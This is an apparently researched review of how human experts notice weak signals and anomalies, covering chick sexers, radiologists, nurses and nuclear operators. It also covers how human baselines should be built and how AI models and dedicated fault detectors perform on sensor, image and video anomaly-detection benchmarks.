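Thinking aloud works badly for very fast judgements. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who sorted newly hatched chicks by sex at about 960 an hour. All five could listen to music while they worked, but four said they could not talk, or think about anything else, while examining a chick. Such experts would have to slow down to comment, and might then do the task differently.

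Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, so the person doesn't have to describe what they attended to. Ulrich used it in a University of Idaho dissertation that compared students with professional operators on a simplified simulation of a nuclear plant. Eye tracking and a different measure of attention, called attention-acknowledgement, gave similar patterns, and both detected differences between parts of the operators' task. This agreement supports the measurement, but Linda could have looked at the baby's mottled skin for a long time without it troubling her. Eye tracking also doesn't help with sounds. In the simulator, it would have shown the operator's gaze moving to the reactor panel, which might have suggested that he had seen something there.

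The most direct way to find out whether people depend on a cue is to remove it. If the researchers had silenced the counters in some of the simulated faults, and the operator had then stopped going to the reactor panel, that would have been good evidence that he was responding to the clicks, whatever he said about it. If he had gone anyway, the result would have been harder to interpret, because he might never have used the sound or might have had another cue to fall back on.

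Researchers can also make the cues misleading. Feltovich and colleagues gave children's heart specialists a "garden path" case, in which the early evidence points to the wrong answer, and recorded the arguments the doctors used to explain away the signs that they were mistaken. Such an experiment can show whether an expert gives a sign enough weight, which is difficult to learn by interviewing experts about their successes. In all of these experiments, though, the researcher has to suspect a cue before withholding or altering it, and that suspicion often has to come from an interview or from watching people work.

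### Can people report what they noticed?

The main objection to relying on interviews is that people are often wrong about the causes of their own judgements. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked whether it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. People tend to explain a choice by naming whatever cause seems plausible.

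This result is worrying for anyone who collects cues. Nurses know that mottled skin can mean infection, so a nurse who has correctly suspected one might plausibly mention it afterwards. Darlene may have been reacting to how still the baby lay, and named the mottling because it made sense. A novice could give the same answer from the same textbook knowledge, and the interviewer could not tell the two answers apart.

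Klein and colleagues partly address this problem by having interviewers ask what information people recall using, rather than why they made a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people usually know what they are attending to. A nurse who reports that the baby's skin was mottled is describing something she saw, which she is well placed to do. But asking what information she *used* is still a question about causes. The shoppers could have described the stockings accurately and would still have answered that question wrongly. The most reliable answers are therefore about what was visible and what the person expected, and the least reliable are about which of those things mattered. Answers to many "what if" questions are also among the least reliable, because they require people to predict how they would have judged a case that never happened.

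The nurse's memory is also a problem, because by the time of the interview she knows what was wrong with the baby. She may remember signs that fit the diagnosis more clearly than signs that didn't, or recall noticing them earlier than she did. Going through the incident several times may bring back forgotten details, but it may also make her more confident about details she has unknowingly filled in. The hospital's records can confirm a temperature and when someone measured it, but they are unlikely to show whether the baby "looked funny" when the nurse walked past.

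Klein and colleagues add that putting a cue into words can distort it, usually by oversimplifying it, even when the expert remembers it accurately. "Temperature unstable" is a fair summary of what Darlene read on the chart, but it leaves out that Linda had been turning up the heat.

Klein and colleagues treat the interviews only as a source of hypotheses, so a cue that an expert mentions still has to be tested, either against records of what happened to many patients or in an experiment that gives the cue to some people and withholds it from others. Testing addresses the worry about false reports well, since it can expose a cue that makes no difference. It does much less about omissions, because a cue never becomes a hypothesis if no expert mentions it and nobody sees an expert react to it. A list of cues from interviews may well be incomplete even after every cue on it has passed a test.

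### Teaching the cue to novices

Biederman and Shiffrar made a cue explicit and then tested it in their study of chick sexers. Egg producers want to separate males early because males lay no eggs and are expensive to feed. The sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. The five professionals in the study estimated that they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy and several years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4 percent. Hatcheries paid them by the number of birds they sexed correctly, so they had reason to know their accuracy.

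Chick sexing has a reputation as a skill that nobody can explain. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats a remark from Horsey's paper, in which a sexer recalls a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They gave him 18 published pictures of chicks' vents and asked him to circle the important area in each. In the circled areas, they saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They sketched this difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes. Asking experts to point to a cue and then confirm the researchers' description of it may be a better way to get at tacit knowledge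 than asking for a rule, because experts can point and recognise easily.

The researchers then tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male, so guessing would give about 50 percent. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Both groups sorted the pictures again in a different order. The five professionals also sorted the pictures. The final column shows each group's estimated accuracy if each type of chick had come up as often as it does in commercial flocks.

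| Group | First attempt | Second attempt | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices given the instructions | 60.5% | 84% | 65.3% before, 89.8% after |
| Novices given no instructions (16 people) | 59.0% | 54.1% | not reported |
| Professionals | 72% | none | 84.1% |

The uninstructed group got slightly worse, so practice does not explain the improvement. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and each group came from a different university, but both groups started at almost the same level.

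The novices could have become more accurate by using a different rule from the professionals, so Biederman and Shiffrar correlated the share of correct answers each group gave for each picture. The correlation between novices and professionals rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards, higher than the 0.57 they found when they split the professionals into two groups and compared them with each other. One picture showed a female whose bead was concave but looked convex from the camera's angle, and all five professionals called it a male, the mistake to expect from people judging by the bead's shape.

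The test was unfair to the experts, so the table is weak evidence that novices can overtake them after a minute's reading. The pictures came from a guide to rare and difficult types, and the professionals never got the most common types wrong. They were also used to handling live chicks. When a chick is ambiguous, a sexer can squeeze and release the bead to see how its shape changes, which is impossible with a picture. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that this accounts for much of the gap between the experts' adjusted score of 84 percent and their accuracy of more than 99 percent at work. If so, the experts scored lower partly because the test unintentionally left out a cue they use at work. The novices had also not learned to open a live chick's vent without injuring it.

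The rule also covers less of the skill than the results suggest. The sexers said they looked at the bead, but they also said they matched each chick to one of many "types". Estimates of the number of types ranged from 45 for each sex to more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that sexers need to know these types to sort the uncommon birds whose beads do not show the usual shape, and that learning them takes up most of the years of practice after the first few months. They suggest that an album of rare types could help sexers learn faster. None of the sexers could remember seeing even a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having an expert check the results.

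A similar experiment on the nurses' cues would be harder to run. The bead is a single feature that a person can see at a glance, and cutting a chick open shows its sex. The signs of sepsis develop over hours and vary from baby to baby, and sepsis can be hard to confirm even with a blood culture. Still, researchers could give new nurses a page describing the cues from the interviews, then have them and a group of experts review the records of babies who did and did not turn out to have sepsis. As with the chicks, the researchers should check whether the new nurses became more accurate and whether they started to make the experts' mistakes.

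## How much better than novices are experts, and what do they still miss?

In expert-novice studies, such as Biederman and Shiffrar's comparison of professional chick sexers with students, researchers give more and less experienced people the same cases and compare how many anomalies each group reports and how many false alarms it raises. Experts are usually better than novices at finding the kind of anomaly they are looking for, but their advantage is much less reliable for other kinds. They also miss more when anomalies are rare.

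### What can distort the comparison

Years in a job are an imperfect measure of skill. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) takes two conditions for expertise from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The cues in training must reflect real patterns, and the setting must be regular enough for people to learn them. A nurse who never heard which babies later developed sepsis could work for twenty years without getting better at spotting it.

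Experts are also scarce and busy, so the groups tend to be small. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reviewed 14 articles on medical staff and students who missed unexpected things. Several compared people with more and less experience, but often had too few in each group to support a conclusion.

Experts and novices usually differ in more than what they can perceive. Novices have to learn the task while they do it, which uses up attention that experts have to spare. Experts may also be older and more motivated, and people who were bad at the job may have left it. In one of the larger studies that Hults and colleagues discuss, about 58 percent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on a car's dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, compared with 33 percent of experienced officers. This could be because the officers knew where to look for a gun,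 or because they found the rest of the stop so routine that they had attention left over.

### Cue use in electricity control rooms

Testing how well people use cues is one way to avoid the problem with years of service. In *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) did this by giving five online tasks to 38 men who ran electricity distribution networks from four Australian control rooms.

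| Task | What the operator did | What counted as better cue use |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Selected the area of most concern on a diagram of a substation | A faster choice |
| Recognition | Studied a diagram for 20 to 60 seconds, then chose which of five conditions it had shown | More correct answers |
| Association | Rated how closely two phrases were related, such as "overhead lines" and "low voltage" | More varied ratings, given faster |
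| Discrimination | Chose a response to an incident, then rated how much each of its features mattered | More varied ratings |
| Prioritization | Had 90 seconds to open items of information about a problem | Departing from the order in which the items were listed |

Varied ratings count as a sign of skill because someone who understands a problem should rate some features as important and others as irrelevant. But only the recognition task scored operators on whether their answers were correct.

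A statistical procedure then sorted the operators into 14 with higher cue use and 24 with lower cue use. The higher group had spent slightly less time as network controllers, an average of 8.1 years compared with 9.2, though the difference could be due to chance. If the tasks do measure skill, choosing experts by length of service would not have picked out the more skilled operators.

The researchers next observed each operator during two 20-minute periods of ordinary work. A sensor above the right eyebrow used near-infrared light to estimate blood oxygenation in the front of the brain. A larger rise from a resting baseline suggests more mental effort. In the first period, oxygenation rose by 1.10 percent in the higher group and 2.21 percent in the lower group. In the second, it rose by 0.95 and 2.23 percent. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how demanding the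 operators said the work was.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded how often the operators' eyes came to rest, how far they jumped and how widely they ranged. Sturman and colleagues found no difference between the better and weaker cue users on any of these measures, although they had expected the better ones to search more narrowly. Operators who had been controllers for longer did look at a narrower area.

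The study measured mental load during routine work, not how many faults the operators caught. Sturman and colleagues argue that operators who use less effort should have more mental capacity left when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an operator who had simply stopped checking carefully might also show a small rise in oxygenation. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to insert faults and count how many each group noticed.

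### Judging an X-ray in half a second

Radiology offers more direct evidence, because researchers can show many people the same image and know from later tests whether the patient was ill. In "flash" experiments, they show the image too briefly for anyone to search it. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022) describes an early one by Kundel and Nodine, in which experienced radiologists noticed more than 70 percent of the abnormalities in X-rays shown for a fifth of a second. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1, where 0 means guessing.

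*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and Cooper, 2016) also reports a d′ of about 1 for radiologists who saw a mammogram (a breast X-ray) for half a second. The radiologists could tell that something was wrong but could locate it no better than chance. They could often identify a cancer case even from an image of the unaffected breast. Like the neonatal nurse who thought a baby "just looked funny", they seem to have responded to the whole picture before they could point to a particular sign.

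A d′ of 1 is well above chance but far too weak for screening. An unbiased observer with that sensitivity would flag about 69 percent of abnormal cases and 31 percent of normal ones. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. In a group of 1,000 women with four cancers, this observer would find about three of them and send roughly 300 healthy women for more tests.

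People without medical training do worse than radiologists, but how much worse depends on the task. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), untrained people could not tell the mammograms apart at better than chance, whether they had half a second or unlimited time. Extra time also made little difference to the radiologists. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, which tested very brief views, radiologists found 64 percent of the lung nodules (small growths). Untrained people found 49 percent, which was above chance after accounting for false alarms.

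These averages also make first impressions look more dependable than they are. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists gave their impressions of the same mammograms on two occasions, seeing each image for half a second. Only 13 radiologists' two sets of answers reached an agreement of 0.6, where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered the minimum for reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was only 0.31.

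At least some of the skill comes from practice with feedback. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people nine training sessions in which the only feedback was each image's category. Afterwards, twelve of them had a higher d′ for every category of mammogram, including those with no visible lesion, although nobody had told them what to look for.

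### Findings that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, the radiologists knew what they were looking for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists notice something they are not looking for. They asked 24 radiologists to search for lung nodules in five chest CT scans, each a stack of at least 100 cross-sectional images. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists, or 83 percent, did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016), eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else.

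Four radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the 25 untrained people who did the same task saw it, so the radiologists did slightly better. If experience made no difference, all four people who noticed it would still be radiologists about one time in twenty. Hults and colleagues describe a much larger study that gives little reason to think experience helps. In that study, De Cassai and colleagues hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and showed it to 699 anaesthetists and trainees. About 5 percent reported it. The rate was 5.4 percent among those with up to five years' experience and 2.7 percent among those with 16 years or more.

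Radiologists who miss a gorilla in a scan might still notice a real disease. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) therefore used a real abnormality. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across. Thirty-three of the radiologists (66 percent) missed the tumour and 15 (30 percent) missed the lymph nodes.

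Participants who missed the tumour had about as many years of experience as those who reported it, and were about as good at finding nodules. Chest specialists did no better than the rest. Further experience therefore gave no detectable protection against missing the tumour. But everyone in the study had at least some training in radiology, so it leaves open whether radiologists are more likely than laypeople to notice a tumour.

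The true miss rate may have been higher. Williams and colleagues counted a radiologist as having noticed the tumour if they answered yes when asked directly whether the last scan showed signs of breast cancer. Three of the 17 who said yes had also answered no to at least one broader question about whether the scan seemed different or contained any other medical findings, so some of them may have been guessing.

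To check that the tumour was easy enough to see, the researchers showed the same scan to another 30 radiologists and asked them to tick which abnormalities were present, from a list that included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. This time only one missed the tumour and three missed the lymph nodes. The change in instructions probably explains most of the fall in the share who missed the tumour, from 66 percent to 3 percent. The second group also worked online and had only two scans to read, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

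Even so, the second group's checklist included "breast mass", which made it a focused instruction with several targets rather than an open one. The study therefore does not show how many radiologists would have reported the tumour if asked simply to report everything significant. A study by Garg and colleagues, also in the review by Hults and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Specialists who gave brain scans a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in all but four or five patients, on average.

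Hults and colleagues point out that radiologists know they should watch for incidental findings, so a missed tumour may not strictly be inattentional blindness. This distinction matters to psychologists studying attention but doesn't change the consequences for the patient.

### Missing the second abnormality

Radiologists can also miss an abnormality they are looking for because they have already found another one. In the 1960s, researchers named this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that radiologists felt satisfied after the first finding and stopped too soon. No one tested the theory for about 30 years. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) reports that when Berbaum and colleagues did, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one. Many researchers now prefer the more neutral name "subsequent search misses".

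Early stopping may still be part of the explanation. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) reports an experiment modelled on reading medical images, in which people who missed a second target did tend to end their search early. The two results may differ because the tasks did. Whatever causes these misses, a test with only one anomaly per case cannot detect them, and real systems often have several faults at once.

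### How rarity changes what people report

Anomalies are far more common in most laboratory tests than at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured how this affects experts. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. Half showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. Each case was read by one of 14 radiologists, who did not know it was a test. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where prevalence was 50 percent.

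The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20 percent of the healthy cases against 27 percent in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

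Evans and colleagues think that people adopt a stricter response criterion when targets are rare. This is often sensible, since an ambiguous shape probably isn't cancer if almost none of the patients have cancer. But it may not be the full explanation, because the error rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a change of criterion alone would leave d′ the same. With only 50 cancers, though, this difference could easily be due to chance.

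The two settings also differed in what follows a false alarm. In the clinic it means an anxious woman and further tests, while in the laboratory it has no consequences, which could have made the radiologists readier to report a cancer there. Evans and colleagues accept that they could not separate this effect from that of prevalence, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. But *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) describes an experiment with a simpler search task that varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

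### Long periods of watching

The idea that people miss more the longer they keep watch dates from the Second World War, when radar operators began to detect fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two places instead of one. Their performance also fell after about half an hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other laboratory tasks.

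Declining vigilance may be less of a problem for experts who control their own work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts detected cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, which took most of them more than two hours. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for tests fell from 4.66 percent at the start of a session to 3.24 percent at the 200th woman.

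Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret this as the experts adopting a stricter criterion without losing sensitivity. The experts apparently recalled so many doubtful cases at the start that they could later recall fewer without missing more cancers. In a similar Norwegian study, the number of cancers detected fell by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases, so becoming stricter can lead to more missed cancers.

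Control room operators may not be as safe from lapses in attention as the mammogram readers, who chose when to rest and could keep each image on the screen until they had decided. Operators often can do neither, and a brief change in a reading may disappear before anyone looks. However, Mumaw and colleagues' fieldwork in nuclear plants showed that operators do not spend their shifts staring at a single clock.

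### Holding on to a first explanation

People can also notice a sign, explain it away and carry on. Andersen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in recordings of five crews of licensed nuclear operators, who worked through two emergencies in a research simulator in Norway. In the first emergency, tubes leaked in two of the plant's three steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water into steam. A small leak began in generator 2 after 12 minutes. A worse one began in generator 3 after 20 minutes and grew until a tube ruptured completely.

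Each leak let radioactive water into the steam side of the plant, so the crews needed to isolate both generators. But a radiation monitor can pick up "shine" from a larger leak nearby, so the crews could explain the readings at generator 2 without a second leak. Three of the five crews proceeded as if only one generator was leaking at a time. Some had first blamed the readings at generator 3 on shine from generator 2, then reversed the explanation while still assuming a single leak.

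Most of the crews that missed the second leak had considered it. Crews 1 and 2 sent someone to take samples from generator 2, never asked for the results, and dropped the idea. In crew 4, two members repeatedly suggested testing the generator, but the supervisor disagreed. Crew 3 found the leak only because a field operator, played by the experimenters, phoned to report radiation at both generators. Crew 5 was the only one to ask for the information, follow it up and act on it unprompted. Its members had talked from early on about a ruptured "generator or generators".

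Andersen and colleagues attribute the misses partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They also suspect that the emergency procedures made this bias worse, because crews could follow them to treat the symptoms without having to find the cause. Both explanations are tentative, since the study was an exploratory re-analysis of five crews with no novices for comparison. Shine was a reasonable explanation at first, because it is common and the pressure in generator 2 stayed steady for long periods. The clearer mistake was ordering a sample that could have settled the question and then forgetting about it.

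### What a human baseline for AI must specify

Comparing an AI agent with human experts requires a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same test. This baseline can vary widely depending on how researchers obtain it.

Evaluations should specify who the experts were, including their experience of the particular system and, where possible, some measured evidence of skill. The nuclear crews were licensed and well trained, but the simulator reproduced a plant in another country, so they were partly new to it. One case is also not enough to rank people. Crew 5 scored highest overall in the first emergency, with 4.7 out of 5, but scored only 2.5 in the second, where crew 2 came first with 4.0. Even that drop is little evidence of how well the crew noticed problems, because crew 5 did better than any other crew at identifying one of the two main leaks and lost most of its marks for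 how it cooled the reactor.

The baseline should also include the exact wording of the request, because a model can be compared fairly only with people who received the same instruction. On the scan with the breast tumour, radiologists found the tumour 34 percent of the time when asked to mark nodules and 97 percent of the time when given a checklist. An AI model that found it 80 percent of the time would look far better than the experts or clearly worse, depending on which figure its developers chose.

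Researchers also need to report how rare the anomalies were and how rare the participants believed them to be. People who know they are in an experiment expect something to happen, and a baseline from a test where half the cases are abnormal will probably overstate how many anomalies they would catch at work. Researchers should report the number of false alarms alongside the number of hits, since both tend to change with rarity.

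Finally, a score may measure one person or a team. Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, argues that teams are not necessarily better, because a team can attend to more cues than any of its members but can also suppress or obscure early signs. In Crew 4, for example, two members suspected the second leak, but the crew as a whole missed it. Recording both what each person noticed and what the team did would show this difference.

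Pooling people's answers changes the score even if they never speak to each other. Suppose two readers each miss 30 percent of cancers and wrongly flag 20 percent of healthy women, and a clinic recalls a woman if either reader flags her. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 9 percent of cancers but recall 36 percent of healthy women. Real readers tend to miss some of the same difficult cases, so the gain would be smaller. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that examines a case several times and reports anything it finds on any attempt, so its score should be compared with that of several people working under the same rule.

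## Can AI models pick up weak signals in images, sound and sensor data?

General AI models can detect some weak signals when told to look for them, but how well they do depends heavily on the kind of data. In tests from 2025 and 2026, one model detected a gradual drift in a single sensor very well, several flagged large numbers of flawless products as defective, and none could reliably detect a faulty machine from its sound. Software built to detect faults usually did better. The models were told what to look for, so these tests do not show whether a model would mention an anomaly it came across while doing something else.

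### How a dedicated fault detector works

A dedicated fault detector follows the approach Isermann describes, comparing each measurement with a model's prediction instead of a fixed limit. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and raises an alarm when the difference, called the residual, passes a threshold. Many newer detectors learn the model from data recorded during normal operation. Some detectors forecast the next reading. Others, called autoencoders, compress a stretch of data into a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the data differ from normal operation. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes an autoencoder for reactor data.

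A detector can also check whether several readings agree. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) tested a system for nuclear control rooms that could warn of a faulty turbine control valve by detecting that the turbine pressure did not match the valve position and the steam flow. Such a mismatch can appear even when all three readings are within their own limits.

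Small residuals may never pass the threshold one at a time, so engineers sometimes add them up with a cumulative-sum test. After each reading, the test updates a running total:

S(now) = the larger of 0 and S(before) + residual − k

Here k is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when the total S exceeds a threshold h. While the residuals are only noise, subtracting k keeps pulling the total back to zero. A second total, with the signs of the residuals reversed, detects downward drift.

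In an invented example, a tank should stay at 70°C, and its readings normally vary by up to half a degree. The fixed alarm is set at 75°C. After the second hour, a fault begins to warm the tank by 0.2 degrees an hour. The cumulative-sum test uses an allowance of k = 0.5 and a decision threshold of h = 4.

| Hour | Reading (°C) | Residual | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
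| 2 | 69.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 70.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 70.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 71.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 71.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 71.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 71.9 | 1.9 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The cumulative-sum test raises an alarm at hour 11, while the fixed limit would not raise one until about hour 27. A threshold of 2 degrees on each residual would raise one only an hour or two after the cumulative-sum test, so in this case most of the gain comes from comparing readings with a prediction. Adding up the residuals matters more when a fault stays small. If the tank settled 1 degree warmer than predicted, no single residual would reach 2 degrees, but the total would grow by about 0.5 an hour and pass 4 after nine hours.

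With a lower threshold h, the detector would catch the drift sooner but raise more false alarms, so setting h means choosing the detector's response criterion. A detector trained only on normal data doesn't need examples of every fault, but it may flag any unfamiliar condition, including a harmless change in how the plant is running.

### How the data format can hide the signal

A general model usually receives sensor data as text, a plot or an image that other software has prepared. Each step of that preparation can remove a weak signal.

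Each of the usual steps could hide the drift in the tank. If the software sent one average for the 11 hours, the model would receive 70.9°C and no trend. If it converted a sensor range of 0 to 500°C into whole numbers from 0 to 100, every reading in the table would become 14. On a plot 400 pixels high with an axis from 0 to 500°C, all the readings would fall within two pixels of one another. If the model had room for only the last three readings, it would receive 71.6, 71.4 and 71.9, which look steady.

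In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) rescaled satellite readings to whole numbers and cut them into short windows. The models received 500 or 1,000 readings at a time for tasks with one sensor, but only 10 or 20 time steps, or 5 to 10 seconds, for tasks with many sensors. The researchers had chosen the window sizes that worked best in trial runs, so longer windows might not have helped. But a model given only 10 seconds of readings cannot find a drift that takes minutes to appear.

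Models are often given summaries instead of raw numbers, which spares them from reading long tables. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, found that models detected faults in a simulated air-conditioning system best when they received statistics such as the mean, range and trend of each sensor. But separate statistics for each sensor don't show whether two readings changed at the same moment, and the premature baby's tremors and falling oxygen were so suspicious because they happened together.

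A summary of sensor readings can also hide which component is at fault. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes software that calculates figures such as total power and average heater temperature, then adds them to the question an operator asks a language model. The average could hide one heater that was running hot unless the prompt also included each heater's reading.

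### Odd objects and surprising videos

Two widely reported results suggested that AI models are bad at noticing what people find obvious. Both came from models that are now old, and neither is a clean test of detection.

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduced SalBench, a benchmark of pictures that each contain one object unlike the others. The model has to list how that object differs, choosing from features such as colour, size, shape and pattern. On about 2,000 photographs of real scenes, GPT-4o scored 47.6 and Claude Sonnet 48.2. The paper's abstract describes GPT-4o's score as percent accuracy, but the results table lists it as an F1 score, which falls when a model omits a correct feature or adds a wrong one. On artificial grids where the odd shape differed in only one way, GPT-4o scored 89.2.

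Telling GPT-4o where the odd object was did not help. Its score on the photographs was 47.3 when the prompt gave the object's coordinates and 42.6 when a red box marked it. These hints should have raised the score if the model's main problem was finding the object. Instead, it seems to have struggled to name the right set of features, which is also harder for a person than spotting one red apple among green ones.

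The other benchmark, BlackSwanSuite, uses more than 1,600 "fail" videos in which something unexpected happens. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used 1,600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle*, GPT-4o answered 65 percent of questions correctly when it saw the beginning and end of a video and had to work out what happened in between, compared with 90 percent for people. When GPT-4o saw the whole video and had to reconsider an earlier guess, it scored 60 percent and people scored 92 percent. In one video, a man swings a pillow near a Christmas tree and knocks off ornaments, which hit a woman. The model guessed that he was aiming at someone and kept that guess after seeing the whole clip.

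This resembles the behavior of the nuclear crews who held on to the idea of a single leak, but poor perception explains part of it. Another model, LLaVA-Video, had evidently been missing some of what was on the screen, because it improved by 6.4 percent when detailed human-written descriptions replaced the video. Further explanations added 3.6 percent.

### Defects in industrial images

More recent models have been tested directly on whether they can tell if a manufactured item is defective. *MMAD* (2024) is a benchmark of 8,366 images covering 38 kinds of product and 244 kinds of defect. In the standard setup, the model also receives a picture of a normal item for comparison. One of the benchmark's seven tasks is to decide whether the item has a defect, and guessing would score 50 percent.

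*Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 70.0 percent on that task, barely above GPT-4o's 68.6, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.4. The paper compared these scores with those from the original human test, in which "experts" scored 95.2 percent and ordinary participants 86.9.

The gap between models and experts was largest in detecting and locating defects. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched the experts at classifying defects (73.9 percent against 75.0) and beat them at recognising products. But it located defects correctly only 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for the experts. The models often fail to find defects, even though they seem to encode a good deal of knowledge about products and defects.

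The human scores are only a rough guide, since they come from three experts and five ordinary participants, who answered 177 examples. The experts were researchers in industrial anomaly detection rather than working inspectors. *RobustMAD* (2026) also criticises the benchmark's multiple-choice format because it does not reflect the open-ended questions people ask during real inspections.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish missed defects from false alarms. *MMR-AD* (2026) reports both kinds of error for general models and dedicated image detectors. The results below are for VisA, an image set that includes complex products.

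| System | Defective items it flagged | Flagged items that were defective | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 89.1% | 71.4% | 73.0% |
| PatchCore (dedicated) | 80.3% | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| HGAD (dedicated) | 91.5% | 92.1% | 90.6% |

GPT-5 caught more defects than PatchCore, but mostly because it flagged more items overall. The published figures imply that it called roughly 70 percent of normal items defective, compared with about 13 percent for PatchCore. Its sensitivity (d′) was around 1, compared with around 2 for PatchCore, though both values are rough because the figures are averages over several products. GPT-5 also often flagged a defective item without correctly locating the defect. On VisA, it located only 31 percent of the defects, even though a predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped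 the defect by a tenth.

The comparison favours the dedicated detectors in two ways. They had learned from all the normal training images of each product, while GPT-5 had one normal image to compare with. Some of the gap therefore comes from this difference in preparation. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave its best score, which nobody could do on a real production line. Further training can improve general models too. After training on other inspection images, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 65.9 to 74.9 percent on VisA. It reached 79.0 percent when the prompt also listed the defects that each product might have and told it to ignore other small differences.

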